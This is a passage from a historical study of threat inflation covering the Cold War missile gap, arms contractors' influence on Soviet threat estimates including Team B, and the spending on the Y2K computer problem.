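The U-2 could not settle the argument, because it had photographed the test ranges but not most of the places where the Soviets might put missiles. Eisenhower had also stopped the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy because he worried about Soviet protests. On 1 May 1960 Soviet air defences shot down Francis Gary Powers, whose route was to cover Tyuratam and two suspected missile sites in the north. The flights over the Soviet Union then ended.

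Photographs can show that a country has no missiles only if they cover much of the area where missiles could be. Suppose a country has 150 launchers at 15 sites scattered at random (the numbers are invented). If aircraft have photographed a tenth of that area, the chance that they have missed every site is 0.9 to the 15th power, or about one in five, so finding no launchers is weak evidence that there are none. If satellites have photographed half the area, the chance falls to about one in 33,000.

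The CIA's first reconnaissance satellite, CORONA, worked on the fourteenth attempt, in August 1960. That one mission brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's, but they improved, and by the summer of 1961 interpreters could tell that the suspected sites were either not ICBM sites or still in early construction. All the agencies could examine the same pictures, which also gave them an independent check.

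Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet military intelligence colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told his handlers in the spring of 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. His word alone did not persuade the US intelligence agencies, which in June still thought the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers. In early September a panel that had seen the new photographs concluded that no more than 25 launch pads were operational. Two weeks later the agencies cut their estimate to 10 to 25, although the Air Force still disagreed about how fast the Soviet missile force would grow.

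### The British estimates

British analysts offer the best comparison, because they worked from raw intelligence that was very similar to the Americans', and perhaps the same. Between 1957 and 1961 they estimated the Soviet ICBM force more accurately than the Americans did, but for most of that period they did badly on medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could reach Britain from Soviet territory.

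The British analysts' success with ICBMs shows that the evidence could support estimates other than the American ones. It also fits the idea that self-interest inflates estimates, since no British service was asking for ICBMs of its own. But the same analysts then estimated shorter-range missiles badly. Those missiles threatened Britain, so British officials had a stake in the estimates. But a poor estimate can be too high or too low, and that stake explains little unless the errors consistently favoured somebody's budget.

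The more likely cause is the assumptions analysts in each country made when they lacked evidence, together with their reluctance to revise their estimates. British officials could also reason from the worst case. In 1952 they judged that, without real knowledge of Soviet rockets, the only safe course was to assume the enemy could do at least as well as Britain. Interest may influence which assumption an analyst finds natural, but one cannot tell from the comparison how often it did.

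### Khrushchev's boasts

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the overestimate. In February 1959 he announced that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles", and he bragged that its factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Proctor and Inlow, who later led the CIA's search for Soviet missiles, accepted the claim about mass production as fact in a paper that June. When Khrushchev's son once asked him why he exaggerated, he replied, "The important thing was that Americans believed in our power."

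Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles were similar to a company's warnings about its own product. Many Americans believed him because he was in a position to know and seemed to be admitting to a threat, but he gained standing from being feared. The historian Timothy Naftali, who has studied the Soviet leadership's records, argued at the JFK Library forum that Khrushchev bluffed because he knew he was behind and feared the United States would take advantage of it. The bluff made his position worse by encouraging the Americans to build more missiles.

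### What Kennedy was told

Eisenhower doubted the missile gap from the start, partly because of the bomber gap. When the new charges spread in 1958, he had his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, find out why the predicted bombers had never appeared. Goodpaster reported that the forecasts had assumed a second Bison factory, which the Soviets never built. This gave Eisenhower a precedent for judging the new charges, and in this case it was a good guide. But he could not tell Congress about the U-2, so his denials sounded complacent. Meanwhile, the Air Force leaked its own higher figures to the press.

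Senator John F. Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1958 Senate campaign and again in his 1960 presidential campaign. Day disputes the popular story that Kennedy did not learn the truth until he took office, citing a letter from Dulles to Eisenhower. Dulles wrote that he had briefed Kennedy on 23 July 1960 and Johnson, by then Kennedy's running mate, five days later. Each briefing lasted more than two hours and covered Soviet missiles. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles referred him to the Defense Department. In October Kennedy was still saying on television that the Soviets were "going to be ahead of us" in missiles in the early 1960s.

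The briefing does not show that Kennedy lied. In July 1960 the official forecast was still 140 to 200 Soviet launchers by mid-1961, and the CIA was a week from publishing its new figure of 400 ICBMs for mid-1963. An accurate briefing could have left him believing in the gap. He was at fault for presenting a forecast as settled when the government's own experts disputed it, and for choosing the Air Force's figures over what administration officials told him. At least once he argued more carefully that, since nobody could be certain, he wanted the country "to err on the side of security".

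In February 1961 Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap. The intelligence agencies were less sure. The NSA analyst later recalled that the agencies could have told Kennedy there was no gap around the time of his inauguration, but the estimate of June 1961 contradicts him. In a secretly recorded conversation, McNamara later blamed the myth on "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon". Kennedy joked that he was one of the patriotic and misguided men who had spread it.

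### Whether the estimates caused the scare

Stoertz wrote his 1968 paper to help the director of the CIA brief the incoming Nixon administration. He conceded that the agencies had "grossly overestimated" the Soviet force, but argued that their estimates "contributed" to the crisis and "did not cause it". He blamed the Soviet successes of 1957, which impressed the analysts as much as everyone else, and the public habit of comparing possible Soviet forces with planned American ones. The agencies had not made such comparisons or published their figures.

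Stoertz was defending his own work, but the order of events partly supports him. Sputnik and the Gaither report both came before the December 1957 estimate, so the estimate did not start the alarm. His argument is weaker for the later years, because McElroy's ratio, the Air Force's leaks and Kennedy's speeches all depended on official forecasts.

The CIA filed his paper with a note that Sherman Kent, who oversaw the NIEs, had dictated on 14 February 1961 for use in briefing Congress. Kent was confident about the design and performance of the Soviet missile, but the evidence on how many the Soviets were building was "fragmentary and equivocal". He wrote that the analysts would have preferred to give no numbers. They could have waited for better evidence on a less important weapon, but they gave figures for the ICBM because it was the one threat to American security that had no answer. Few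 people outside the agencies heard Kent's reservations.

The American missile programme did not shrink along with the forecasts. Once it was clear that the United States was far ahead, Kennedy asked McNamara why they had to buy so many missiles. According to Naftali, the answer was again based on what the Soviet Union could do, because the United States might fall behind within four years if the Soviets began a major programme immediately. The administration went on to build 1,000 ICBMs.

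## Arms makers and Soviet threat estimates, 1959–1989

The Kennedy administration's 1,000 ICBMs were Minutemen, which Boeing assembled. Boeing therefore gained from the missile gap, as it had from the bomber gap, but a company can profit from a scare it did not start. To judge how much arms makers contributed to these scares, we need to know what their executives told politicians, what they advertised and whom they hired. The best-documented case is that of Thomas Lanphier, a vice-president of Convair, the General Dynamics division that made the Atlas missile.

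### Lanphier's figures

Lanphier was a wartime fighter pilot who had worked for Symington when Symington ran the Air Force. He joined Convair in 1954, and Time magazine described him as the key man in its long-range planning for the Atlas. He was still a colonel in the Air Force Reserve. When he went with Symington to see Dulles in August 1958, he had ties to the missile's manufacturer, to its main customer and to a senator who wanted more missiles.

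Dulles's two visitors thought his count of six long-range Soviet tests was far too low. When he asked where their numbers came from, they answered, "From your own and other elements of the national intelligence system." Later that month Symington, in *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower*, gave the President two rival counts, one of about 60 firings in 1957 and 20 so far in 1958, and the other of about 45 and 10. He suggested that the 1958 figures were lower only because analysts had not yet worked through the raw data.

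Eisenhower had heard the same thing. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, he told Symington that working-level intelligence officers had reportedly disclosed the material to Lanphier. He objected that people at that level hear scraps of reports, many unreliable, but not the later evaluation. He also reminded Symington of the mistaken bomber forecasts. Symington described his sources as independent, but if Eisenhower was right, the information he brought the President had come from the government's own intelligence agencies by way of an arms maker.

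The United States Intelligence Board's *Status of the Soviet ICBM Development Program* (1958) explains why the interagency committee that searched for the missing tests believed there were none. The committee had very high confidence that American intelligence had detected every launch from the main Soviet test range since November 1957. It thought that at most four earlier firings could have escaped notice, and that probably none had. It counted two ICBM tests and two Sputniks in 1957, and five more ICBM tests by October 1958, one of them a probable failure.

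The committee still kept the forecast of 500 Soviet ICBMs. Its members reasoned that early preparations for such a force would be too small for American intelligence to see. The CIA's member, more alarmed than the rest, thought the Soviets might already have a few missiles ready for an emergency, though he conceded that he had no hard evidence.

Symington could argue for more American missiles without Lanphier's counts. He compared the CIA's own figure of 500 with American plans for 24 ICBMs in 1960 and 120 to 130 by 1962, and concluded that the plans were inadequate on the "accepted figures alone". The first missiles available to fill the shortfall would have been Atlases.

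Lanphier also made his case in public. Time reported that Eisenhower privately suspected "overzealous missilemakers" of stirring up demand for bigger programmes, and gave Lanphier as an example. His attacks on the administration and on rival manufacturers eventually led Frank Pace, the chairman of General Dynamics, to ease him out. Time's *Atlas at the Gap* described a plan by "missilemen" to plug the gap with more Atlases, which they had not yet sold to the Air Force's top command. The Air Force retired its last Atlas ICBMs in 1965.

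### Bomarc against Nike-Hercules

The contractors' rivalry was more open in air defence. Boeing made the Bomarc, an anti-aircraft missile with a range of 200 miles, for the Air Force to defend wide areas. Western Electric made the Nike-Hercules, with a range of 80 miles, for the Army to guard particular cities and bases. In 1959 both firms advertised their missiles in Washington newspapers while Congress was deciding how much to spend on each. The services had already been attacking each other's weapons in the press for years.

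In May McElroy admitted to Congress that his department had "not done very well in making a decision", and said he would not mind being forced to make one. The Senate Armed Services Committee cut $17 million from the $22 million the Army wanted for new Hercules sites. The House Appropriations Committee cut $163 million from the Air Force's $447 million for Bomarc. In what Time called "a shaky compromise", McElroy then kept both missiles but reduced the two programmes by $1.5 billion over several years, because he expected Soviet missiles to become a bigger problem than Soviet bombers. He also gave the Army another $137 million for Nike-Zeus, which was supposed to shoot down missiles.

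Boeing and Western Electric were competing for shares of a budget that both wanted to be large. The agreed forecast of Soviet heavy bombers had by then fallen to between 100 and 150, and neither firm had reason to publicize the drop. Their advertisements may have affected which weapon the country bought, but they are not evidence that contractors influenced the forecasts.

### The inquiry into retired officers

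Members of Congress also suspected that contractors hired retired officers to influence their former colleagues. Senator Paul Douglas, an Illinois Democrat, released figures showing that 88 of the 100 largest contractors employed 721 former officers ranked colonel or above. "They didn't hire those 721 merely for their military knowledge", he said in Time's *Ringing the Brass*.

A subcommittee under F. Edward Hébert, a Louisiana Democrat, handled the House inquiry. A reporter asked Eisenhower about it on 17 June 1959, according to the White House's *President Eisenhower's Press and Radio Conference #161* (1959). He replied that nobody had ever tried to put that kind of pressure on him, and that he had nothing to do with contracting anyway. He thought Congress was justified in looking, but he was less interested in former officers than in the connections of the officials then awarding contracts.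 He added that anyone acting in good faith had nothing to fear.

The subcommittee took testimony from 7 July to 1 September. The House Armed Services Committee (1959) published more than 1,000 pages of it, and another volume on the entertainment that the Martin Company of Baltimore had provided for government officers. Time reported that the opening sessions had produced "no scandal". In January 1960 the committee released a list of the retired generals and admirals who worked for the 100 largest contractors, with their approximate salaries. The Associated Press' *Retired Officers and Salaries With Defense Firms Listed* (1960) began with J. T. McNarney of General Dynamics, a former president of Convair.

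Acquisition Talk's *2,072 retired top brass officers employed at defense firms, circa 1969* (2019) reproduces a February 1969 count by Senator William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat. The top 100 contractors then employed 2,072 retired officers of colonel's or Navy captain's rank and above, almost three times Douglas's figure. Lockheed had 210 and Boeing 169. Some of the growth probably came from Second World War officers reaching retirement. The count does not show what the officers did for their employers, and both Douglas and Hébert were concerned with contracts, not estimates of Soviet strength.

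### Eisenhower's farewell and the contractors' share

On 12 January 1961, Eisenhower told Congress that the bomber gap had always been a fiction and that the missile gap showed every sign of being another. Five days later, in his televised farewell address, he warned against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought, by the military-industrial complex". In the same speech he called a large arms industry necessary, and he did not accuse anyone of inventing a threat. The phrase "whether sought or unsought" covered firms that gained influence merely by being large and employing many people. The next day he complained to reporters that almost every magazine carried advertisements picturing the Titan or the Atlas, and that Americans might come to think their country was engaged in nothing but weapons.

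The evidence supports blaming contractors for only a small part of the missile gap. Government analysts forecast 500 Soviet ICBMs eight months before Lanphier visited Dulles, and they rejected his test counts within three months of the visit. He gave Symington alarming material to take to the President, and his speeches added to the publicity. Other executives may have lobbied without leaving documents, but we can explain the forecasts without assuming that they did.

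Arms makers did have a more direct way to affect the estimates. Greg Thielmann, a former Senate intelligence staff member writing for the Arms Control Association, points out that the government often hires firms to assess foreign missile defences when the same firms could win the contracts to counter them. The panel of missile experts that advised Dulles in 1959 raises a similar problem, because most of its members worked in organisations that stood to gain from a large Soviet threat. Parkinson and Potter list among them Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft, Albert Wheelon of Space Technology Laboratory and William Perry of Sylvania's defence laboratory, along with officers who ran the American missile programmes.

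This panel nevertheless lowered the estimate because the Soviets had carried out so few tests. But the report that Dulles passed to the President in *Memorandum From Allen Dulles to Eisenhower* notes that nobody had positive evidence of Soviet ICBM factories or launch sites. The panel found this "alarming" because it meant that American intelligence was poor. It did not suggest that there might be few sites to find.

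### Estimates that were too low

After 1961, American estimates began to understate the Soviet missile force instead of overstating it. Satellite photographs let analysts count Soviet launchers accurately but did not show what Soviet leaders planned to build next. In 1965 McNamara told an interviewer that the Soviets had decided they had lost the race in numbers and were no longer trying to compete. In fact they were building silos quickly. When the two countries agreed in 1972 to freeze their ICBM forces, the Soviet ceiling was 1,618 launchers, including those under construction, and the American total was 1,054.

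In 1959 analysts assumed that Moscow wanted enough missiles for a first strike. By the mid-1960s many assumed that it would settle for a smaller force than America's. They made both assumptions because they did not have enough evidence. The Air Force and its suppliers would have gained from high forecasts in 1965, as they would have in 1959, but the agreed forecasts were too low. A sceptic who divided every official estimate by ten because of the missile gap would have been badly wrong.

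Albert Wohlstetter, a University of Chicago professor who had worked at RAND, made these errors famous in a 1974 article in *Foreign Policy*. He compared the forecasts that defence secretaries had published with the forces the Soviets later deployed, and found that the deployments usually exceeded even the top of the forecast range. He concluded that the United States was systematically underestimating its opponent. The pattern he found was real, but his comparison began after the missile gap. If he had started in 1957, his comparison would have included some very large overestimates.

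### Team B

Wohlstetter's criticism helped persuade conservatives that the CIA could not be trusted to judge Soviet strength. In 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members came from outside the government, asked for a competing assessment. William Colby, the CIA's director, refused because he doubted that a temporary group could do better than the agencies. His successor, George H. W. Bush, approved the idea in May 1976. Three panels of outside experts received the same secret evidence as the government's analysts. One studied Soviet air defences, another the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and the third Soviet objectives. The name Team B came to refer mainly to the third panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes.

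The organisers had chosen the panel for its opinions, although its access to the evidence made this look like an independent check. Paul Warnke, a former Pentagon official who favoured arms control, wrote that all its members had "made careers of viewing the Soviet menace with alarm". They were mostly scholars, former officials and retired officers, and they stood to gain influence over policy. The panel's findings reached the newspapers soon after Jimmy Carter won the 1976 election. Several of those involved later advised or worked for President Reagan.

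Team B's predictions about weapons were poor. The panel expected the Soviets to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had 235. It described the Soviet economy as large and growing, when growth was slowing. It also argued that the chance of an advanced Soviet research programme on detecting submarines without sonar was greater than zero, a claim that could be made about almost any weapon. Raymond Garthoff, a Brookings Institution scholar who compared the declassified report with the later record, found virtually all of its criticisms of the official estimates mistaken. The panel's mistaken corrections always made the danger look greater.

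The panel's defenders point to its main argument, that Soviet commanders planned to fight and win a nuclear war instead of relying on mutual destruction to prevent one. Pipes claimed in 2003 that the evidence had completely proved him right. The political scientist Richard Betts more usefully separates how a country plans to fight if war comes from whether its leaders want one. Soviet military doctrine was clearly offensive, and hardly anyone in the CIA disputed that. Team B treated the war plans as proof of what Soviet leaders wanted, but there was much more evidence that they wanted to avoid nuclear war at nearly any cost.

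Team B's claims about Soviet military spending had better support. The CIA had recently doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet output that went to the military. But most of the increase came from higher estimates of what the weapons cost to make, so it indicated inefficient factories more than extra missiles.

### *First Strike*

The panel's arguments reached television in *First Strike*, which the San Francisco station KRON broadcast on 14 October 1980, three weeks before the presidential election. The first half dramatised a surprise Soviet attack, using real American crews and bases. Missiles destroy silos and bombers within 34 minutes and kill eight million people, and nine minutes later the President surrenders. In the second half, officials and analysts argued that only the MX, a proposed American ICBM, could remove the danger. They included Paul Nitze, who had advised Team B;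 William Van Cleave, who had been a member; and William Perry, the former Sylvania engineer from the 1959 panel, who was by then the Pentagon's head of research.

All the speakers in the film publicly supported rearmament, and the station later gave opponents half an hour to reply. The station's own staff and freelances made the film with the cooperation of the armed forces, and the credits do not show that an arms maker paid for it. The claim of vulnerability had some basis, because Soviet missiles had become more numerous and more accurate. But the surrender in the film depended on the loss of the American missile submarines, which the film covered only in a closing summary that listed them as destroyed in port or missing at sea. Submarines on patrol were the part of the American force least vulnerable to a Soviet first strike.

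Reagan won the election and continued the MX programme, but his administration could not find a way to base the missile that would both survive an attack and satisfy Congress. From 1986 the Air Force put 50 of the missiles into existing Minuteman silos, the kind the film had shown being destroyed.

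## The year 2000 computer problem, 1993–2000

The year 2000 problem, which newspapers called Y2K or the millennium bug, arose because many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year and so could not tell 2000 from 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs beforehand, and very little went wrong when the date arrived. Few people could check the warnings about the missile gap, because both the Soviet missiles and the American photographs were secret, but a company could test for the year 2000 fault by setting a computer's clock to the last minutes of 1999 and watching what happened at midnight. Even so, engineers and economists still disagree about whether the spending averted a disaster or was mostly wasted.

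### How the fault worked

Programmers in the 1960s had good reason to leave the century out of dates. Storage was very expensive, much of their data was on punched cards with only 80 columns, and they did not expect anyone to be using the programs decades later. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017), Martyn Thomas gives an engineer's account of what followed. He led the consulting firm Deloitte's international Y2K services in the 1990s.

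A program that needs someone's age usually subtracts the year of birth from the current year. For a person born in 1965, two-digit years gave the right answer in 1999 and a wrong one a year later:

*1999: 99 − 65 = 34*

*2000: 00 − 65 = −65*

In 2000, a program that stored years as two digits would subtract 65 from 0 and give the age of someone born in 1965 as -65 instead of 35. Some programs would stop when they produced a negative age. Others would drop the minus sign and treat the 35-year-old as a pensioner of 65. Payroll software at Berlin's German Opera seems to have made the second error in January 2000, when it calculated the age of a child born in 1995 as 95 and denied the parents a family allowance.

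The fault also caused errors in programs that compared or sorted dates, since a bank card that expired in 00 appeared to have expired in 1900. These errors began well before 2000, because cards, loans and insurance policies often end years after they are issued. One insurer sent out renewals for cover from 1996 to 1900.

A separate error concerned 29 February. Years divisible by four are leap years, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400, so 2000 was a leap year. Programmers who knew only the four-year rule got it right by luck, while those who knew the 100-year exception but not the 400-year rule left the day out.

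The most alarming predictions concerned embedded systems, the small computers inside lifts, factory machinery, medical devices and burglar alarms. Owners often could not tell whether a device used the year, and repairing it could mean replacing the equipment. Thomas cites a British government report that estimated that there were about 7 billion embedded systems worldwide in 1996, and research in which around 5 per cent failed tests for the year 2000. A device could fail merely by printing the wrong date. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates and that about three of those had a fault.

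Date errors could still damage a factory. On 31 December 1996, the 366th day of a leap year, the controllers at an aluminium plant subtracted the day count, 366, from 366. Their program accepted only positive numbers, so the result of zero shut the plant down and damaged its equipment. Thomas quotes an account that places the plant in both Western Australia and New Zealand, so the details are uncertain.

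### The warnings and the bill

The best-known warnings came from Peter de Jager, a Canadian who noticed the problem in 1977 as a new computer operator at IBM. According to Time, he told his manager that a banking system would not work in the year 2000, and the manager laughed. In September 1993 the trade paper Computerworld published his article "Doomsday 2000", in which he compared his profession to a driver who sees a crash coming too late to avoid it. IT World Canada later reported that he was not responsible for the headline and judged that he had never been a doomsayer.

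His own writing was not always so calm. In *You've got to be Kidding!*, de Jager (1997) asked readers to imagine every unrepaired program in the world stopping on the same day, with no air traffic, no traffic lights and no deliveries to shops. He began with the words "Unless they are fixed", so he was describing what would happen if nobody acted, but by 1997 many organisations were already acting. He also assumed that every unrepaired program would stop, although many would only print a wrong date.

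The most quoted numbers were estimates of what the repairs would cost. Gartner Group, an American technology research firm, is usually credited with an estimate of $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, collected several others. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999) gave the US Commerce Department's figure of about $100 billion, or $365 for every American.

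| Estimate by | Spending covered | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | $8.34 billion |
| Commerce Department | United States | about $100 billion |
| International Data Corporation (IDC) | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner | United States | $150–225 billion |
| International Data Corporation (IDC) | World | $320 billion |
| A Newsweek journalist | World | $500 billion |

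Even the Commerce Department's total varies. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Putting Y2K Behind It, Commerce Dept. Says* gave it as $114 billion for 1995 to 2001, including $10 billion for the federal government. There was no agreed way to count, and many organisations assumed a dollar per line of code. All these figures measure the market for repairs, but readers can easily mistake a forecast that customers will spend $300 billion for an estimate of the damage they would suffer if they spent nothing.

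Forecasts of damage varied much more. Forrester Research predicted serious failures in essential systems at 300 of the world's largest corporations, according to Archives of IT. In Computerworld Australia's *Global Y2K damages cost $US1.1 trillion*, London analyst Nick Gogerty put worldwide damage at US$1.1 trillion and called official optimism "potentially reckless". Senator Robert Bennett, the Utah Republican who chaired the Senate committee, admitted in June 1998 that he did not know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* (1999).

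Official forecasts became calmer as the date approached, and by the end of 1999 most of them contradicted predictions of collapse. In early 1999, according to Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, Bennett's committee expected minor disruption at home and the most serious trouble abroad. That November, Brown and Campbell predicted at most a temporary effect on American growth, noting that most firms seemed to have already had some year 2000 failures and fixed them without much disruption. The United Nations-supervised International Y2K Cooperation Center told E-Commerce Times readers to expect many errors with a "moderate" combined effect. The Australian Treasury thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*.

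### Who sold the repairs, and who bought them

The computer industry was warning about a defect in its own products, and it could charge for the remedy, whereas cigarette makers had nothing to sell a smoker who believed the warnings about cancer. Thomas found it "particularly irritating" that some programmers earned extremely high salaries for repairing faults they had caused. Deloitte needed so many consultants for its work for General Motors in Europe that it hired an aircraft hangar to house them.

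Salespeople had an interest in making the problem sound fatal. A 1997 column, gihyo.jp's *Pacific Connection*, quotes one adviser who called it "the most devastating virus ever" to infect business computers and told companies they would go out of business if they did not deal with it. De Jager had set up on his own in 1993 as an adviser, speaker and journalist, and later told the Dutch magazine Computable that he now worked only on the year 2000 problem. A conference and trade show on the subject sponsored the web page that carried his 1997 article. Bob Bemer, a programmer who had met only derision when he pressed for four-digit years long before, was an officer of his own year 2000 software firm by the late 1990s. He and de Jager had both seen the fault before there was money in it, so profit does not explain why they believed in it.

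According to Thomas, some suppliers forced customers into needless upgrades, in some cases by refusing to certify equipment that they knew had never contained a clock. By 1997 most audit firms had also told their clients that without proof that critical systems would keep working, the auditors might be unable to approve their accounts. Deloitte both audited companies and sold repairs. Thomas does not suggest that Deloitte used one business to win work for the other, but he concedes that suppliers and consultants who wanted sales partly exaggerated the threat. He adds that some exaggeration was "a necessary step" to get attention. That may excuse the exaggeration, but it was still threat inflation.

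The most prominent critic of the spending, the Australian economist John Quiggin, thinks the sellers were not its main cause. He had written sceptical newspaper articles on the subject in 1999. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he argues that consultants amplified a fear that was already widespread and did not lobby much for government programmes. He thinks the buyers' own incentives did more to drive the spending.

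Suppose a repair costs $1 million, and skipping it carries a one in ten chance of a $4 million failure (the numbers are invented). Waiting would cost the company $400,000 on average, so it should wait. But the manager who recommends waiting gets little of the saving and has a one in ten chance of being blamed. If he recommends the repair and nothing happens, he can say that it worked. Lawsuits added to the pressure to repair, since American jurors tend to punish a company that knew of a small risk and ignored it, and nobody sued a company for spending too much.

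Brown and Campbell expected similar behaviour for other reasons. They thought firms in competitive markets would accept some risk of failure because they could not easily pass on the cost of repairs. Firms with few competitors could pass it on, and would copy each other defensively. Closely regulated firms and government agencies had a strong incentive to find and fix every fault. An organisation could therefore spend far too much even if no consultant had deceived it.

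### Four ways to respond

The most expensive choice was usually to replace the whole system. Suppliers and consultants often recommended this because it earned them more, and many customers then added new features. Thomas reports that these projects often ran into the deadline and that companies cut testing short, which led to later failures that hardly anyone publicised as year 2000 failures. After a hasty replacement, an Australian utility could no longer send accurate bills and ran out of money, and the state government had to rescue it. Lamonts Apparel, an American chain of 38 department stores, spent $10 million on new tills and other equipment and cited the unexpected costs as one reason for its bankruptcy filing.

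Programmers could instead rewrite the old system to store four-digit years. This was the most thorough repair, but they had to change every program, file and database at the same time, along with those of any company that exchanged data with them.

A cheaper repair, called windowing, left the stored dates alone and added a rule for guessing the century:

*if the two digits are below 20, add 2000; otherwise add 1900*

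With this rule, 65 becomes 1965 and 00 becomes 2000, so the person born in 1965 is correctly 35. But someone born in 1915 is recorded as born in 2015, which gives an age of −15. Programmers had to choose a window that suited their data, and two connected systems with different windows could interpret the same date differently. The rule also stops working in 2020. Thomas writes that nobody knows how many such systems remain.

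In 1996, repairing code cost $1 to $2 a line. Analysts expected the price to exceed $4 by 1998 because programmers were scarce, but automated tools improved so much that it fell to a few pennies. Repairing a program of 500,000 lines would have cost $500,000 to $1 million at 1996 prices, more than $2 million at the forecast price, and $25,000 at five cents a line. Companies that began early paid many times more than those that waited, although the latecomers benefited from tools that the early customers had paid for.

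The last choice was to fix on failure, which meant repairing systems only after they broke. It cost nothing in advance, and the eventual cost depended on how long the system was down. All the systems at Godiva, the chocolate company, failed, including the tills in its New York shop, but the company had them working again within three hours. Quiggin would have vigorously repaired the few systems that an organisation could not do without, even briefly, and fixed everything else on failure.

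### The evidence that repairs averted a disaster

The best evidence that the spending was justified comes from tests. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its car plants to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down and nobody could get in or out, and the time clocks stopped working, so the company could not have calculated wages. In 1998 engineers tried the same experiment at a Swedish nuclear reactor, and its computers shut the reactor down. Thomas also reports that the British defence ministry found a fault that would have stopped its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing, and that the US Coast Guard found errors that would have cut off ships' steering.

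The UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) reports that the defence ministry identified more than 30,000 vulnerable systems, about 1,700 of them critical to its work. The ministry found that 35 per cent needed fixing and 18 per cent needed major work, and it spent about £150 million. The Inland Revenue spent £30 million, and ministers claimed that a failure of its tax collection could have cost up to ten times as much. The government was reporting on its own success, and it did not estimate what would have happened if it had repaired only the critical systems.

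In a blog post, *Mini Y2K on the way* (2005), Quiggin calls such test results anecdotes and sees no reason to believe them. That goes too far, because Chrysler's chairman himself described the test in which one of the company's plants locked its workers in, and he had nothing to gain by inventing it. A better objection is that finding a fault does not show how much harm it would have done. A reactor that shuts down when its computers malfunction has gone into a safe state, and somebody would have let the Chrysler workers out.

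The failures in 2000 were mostly trivial, even in the Senate committee's long list. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, made $50 million in payments one day late. In Delaware, 800 slot machines stopped. The Pentagon lost data from intelligence satellites for two and a half hours, which Thomas attributes to a mistaken repair. Thomas also lists 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns, but the committee recorded only minor glitches in non-safety systems at seven American plants and non-critical problems at two in Spain. The committee warned that it had not verified each incident and that many others would never become known, since nobody has a reason to publicise a fault. According to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, Bennett believed that many people abroad had kept quiet out of embarrassment.

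One failure was serious. In January 2000 PathLAN, a computer system in nine British hospitals, began to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women after working perfectly for ten years. More than 150 women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and the hospitals told some high-risk women that they needed no further tests. The error was discovered when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition. This is the strongest evidence against a general rule of fixing systems only after they fail, because a wrong age, unlike a dead till, can go unnoticed and so unrepaired.

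### The countries and firms that did little

If the danger had been as great as the warnings implied, the people who ignored it should have suffered. Italy was the usual example. Its official year 2000 body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated months before 2000 that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. A British body, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. The American and Australian governments announced plans to withdraw all but essential embassy staff from some countries.

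The year 2000 began in Europe hours before it began in New York, without serious problems. On 3 January the director of the International Y2K Cooperation Center reported no serious disruptions anywhere in the world (International Information Programs, *McConnell on Global Effects of Y2K*, 2000). The Senate committee listed failures at courthouses in Naples and Venice, a court in Bari that erased its 1999 data, and problems in 20 small Italian towns. Britain and the United States had spent heavily, and their lists of failures look similar.

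The Center tried to compare spending fairly by dividing each country's 1999 expenditure by its number of telephone lines, a rough guide to how much it relied on electronic systems. Thomas reproduces its figures, which use data from IDC:

| Country | Spending in 1999 | Telephone lines | Spending per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | $97 |
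| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | $38 |

This table weakens both sides. Quiggin writes that European countries had done "little or nothing", but $2.5 billion is a good deal of money, and Italy spent half as much per line as the United States that year. He also claims that heavy spending was confined to English-speaking countries, but some analysts told the committee that Denmark and the Netherlands spent about as much per person as the Americans. However, the table covers only 1999. American organisations had been spending since 1995, and their total of $100 billion works out at about $580 per line. Italy started so late that its total was probably not much above the 1999 figure, which would make the gap in total spending per line wider than two to one.

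Small firms offer a comparison within one country. The United States had more than 23 million small businesses, and surveys before the date found many of them unprepared, but few reported trouble afterwards. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which coordinated the American effort, said that firms seldom report problems they fix quickly. It pointed to surveys in which more than 70 per cent of companies had already had year 2000 failures that the public never heard about. Quiggin takes this to mean that small firms waited for failures and then fixed them, and that this worked. In a later post, *Y2K*, he writes that the official American report concluded that this had been the right approach for small businesses. The passage he quoted in 2005 says only that most problems could be fixed without inconvenience to anyone.

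Quiggin also argues that the result was predictable. Gartner had estimated that 35 per cent of failures would happen during 1999, as organisations began processing dates in the next year, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody had reported a failure of a critical system in 1999, so the best estimate for 2000 was also zero. The argument is good evidence against a sudden collapse but weak evidence about unrepaired critical systems, because organisations had usually repaired critical systems first. Some other systems did fail in 1999. In December faulty card machines refused valid credit cards across Britain, and retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales.

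### Three replies to the comparison

Defenders of the spending reply that Italy relied less on computers than the United States, which had a quarter of the world's computer assets and more connections between systems. This explains part of the difference in spending, but Italy still had computers throughout its banks, factories and telephone network. Quiggin also points out that countries with older machines and programs should have had more trouble, since the fault was most common in old code. Italy's lower dependence on computers could explain why a crisis there would be milder, but not why there was none.

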